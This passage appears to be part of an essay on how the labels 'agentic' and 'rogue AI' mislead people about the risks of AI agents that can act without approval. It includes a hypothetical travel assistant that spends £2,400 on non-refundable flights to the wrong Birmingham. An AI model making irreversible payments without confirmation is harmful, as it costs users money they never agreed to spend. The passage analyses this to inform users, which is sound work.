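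"Agentic" needs a separate test because people see it more in advertisements than in reports of accidents. Researchers could describe the same shopping product to three groups, as an "assistant", an "agentic assistant" or an "assistant that can spend your money without asking", and then ask each group whether the product needs approval before it pays. If the "agentic" group answered no more accurately than the "assistant" group, the word would not have helped them recognize the main risk.

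### How one permission can sound like a feature and a revolt

Suppose a travel company stores its customers' card details and lets its software pay for bookings without approval. The company advertises "an agentic travel assistant that handles everything from search to checkout". A customer asks for a weekend in Birmingham, meaning the one in England, and the software spends £2,400 on non-refundable flights to Birmingham, Alabama. A newspaper reports that a "rogue AI agent" has gone on a spending spree.

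The company allowed the software to make payments without approval. The advertisement makes that permission sound like a convenience, while the headline makes the resulting payment sound like a revolt. "This assistant can spend your money without asking you" would have been more useful to the customer than either. This is an interpretation of how the two words work, and no study cited here has tested it.

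People may also notice the permissions an agent needs, whatever it is called. One participant in Shome and colleagues' study didn't want to give the agent their Google account information, and another said they would plan a trip themselves first and then compare. They became cautious when using a real product meant sharing information or handing over a decision, so a warning may work better at that point than in an advertisement.

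Articles that correct the impression of a revolt can also mislead readers about risk. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild*, an explainer published after the Hugging Face attack, sensibly tells readers that "rogue" doesn't mean that an AI has become conscious. It compares the system to a navigation app that sends a car through a playground because that is the fastest route. But under the heading "Why you can sleep easy", it says that consumer and business AI tools "require explicit human confirmation" for serious actions such as moving money. Some products do, but others let the user or the developer turn confirmation off. A customer who believed the article would have no reason to check the travel assistant's payment settings.
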